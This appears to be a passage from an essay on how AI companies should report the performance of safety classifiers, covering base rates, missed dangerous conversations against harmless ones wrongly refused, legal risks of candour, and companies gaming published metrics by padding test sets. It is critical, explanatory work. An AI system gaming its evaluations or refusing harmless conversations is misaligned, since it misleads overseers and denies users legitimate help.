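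A report can show results for several base rates when the true one is unknown, a problem engineers often raise. Doctors do this too. In *False-negative results of initial RT-PCR assays for COVID-19*, reviewers worked out the consequences of missed infections at base rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, which people working in the field supplied. At 50%, the test would miss between 1 and 27 of the 50 infected people in every 100 tested.

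The decision may not depend on the exact base rate. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 mistaken refusals, the current threshold in the running example is the best of the three whenever between about 40 and 1,170 conversations per million are dangerous. The company doesn't have to know whether the number is 100 or 300, but it needs to be fairly sure that it isn't 10, because then the higher threshold would be better.

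The policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical results. Busy readers will ask for one number, but no single number can show both how many dangerous conversations the classifier misses and how many harmless ones it refuses. One sentence can give both: "In every million conversations, it stops 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and refuses 5,000 harmless ones." *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* suggests following each headline claim with the nearest claim that the evidence doesn't support. Here that would be "We don't know how well it stops people who keep trying." Someone who reads only those two sentences will still be much better informed than someone who has read "97% accurate".

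Lawyers may fear that candour will bring lawsuits or reduce trust in the company. In experiments, adding a numerical range to an estimate reduced trust only slightly, which is mildly reassuring. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases illustrate the risks of deception, but they don't show that candour benefits a company.

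The legal fear is harder to dismiss, because a plaintiff could quote the line "we expect to miss five in every 100" from a report, especially if one of those misses led to a death. But flattering numbers carry a legal risk too. The Raine family's complaint quoted a claim of "up to 99.8% accuracy" against OpenAI. A company that had published an honest miss rate could at least show that it had never promised to catch everything. It is uncertain whether that would help in court, and a cautious company may keep the full figures for its board and regulator.

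Some companies have kept such figures private for years. According to Davy, independent experts commissioned by Facebook urged it in 2019 to publish precision and recall. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate these measures, although it already used them internally. Ambiguous cases do complicate them, but a company can report how often its labellers disagree.

The last objection is that companies will game any metric they have to publish. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a NIST draft applies Goodhart's law to AI testing: a measure that becomes a target can stop being a good measure. CSET calls the same habit "teaching to the test". A company could game the briefing by filling its set of harmless conversations with recipes and small talk, which rarely trigger a weapons filter.

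Expected counts make that trick easier to catch. If the company predicts 500 flags per million and the filter produces 5,000, an auditor can see the discrepancy in the system's logs within days. The logs won't show that the company has understated misses, so the main protection there is an outside tester with conversations the company has never seen. Outside checks are rare for AI tests in general. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-test pairs in their collection had a result from only one party. When several organisations reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% limit about half the time.
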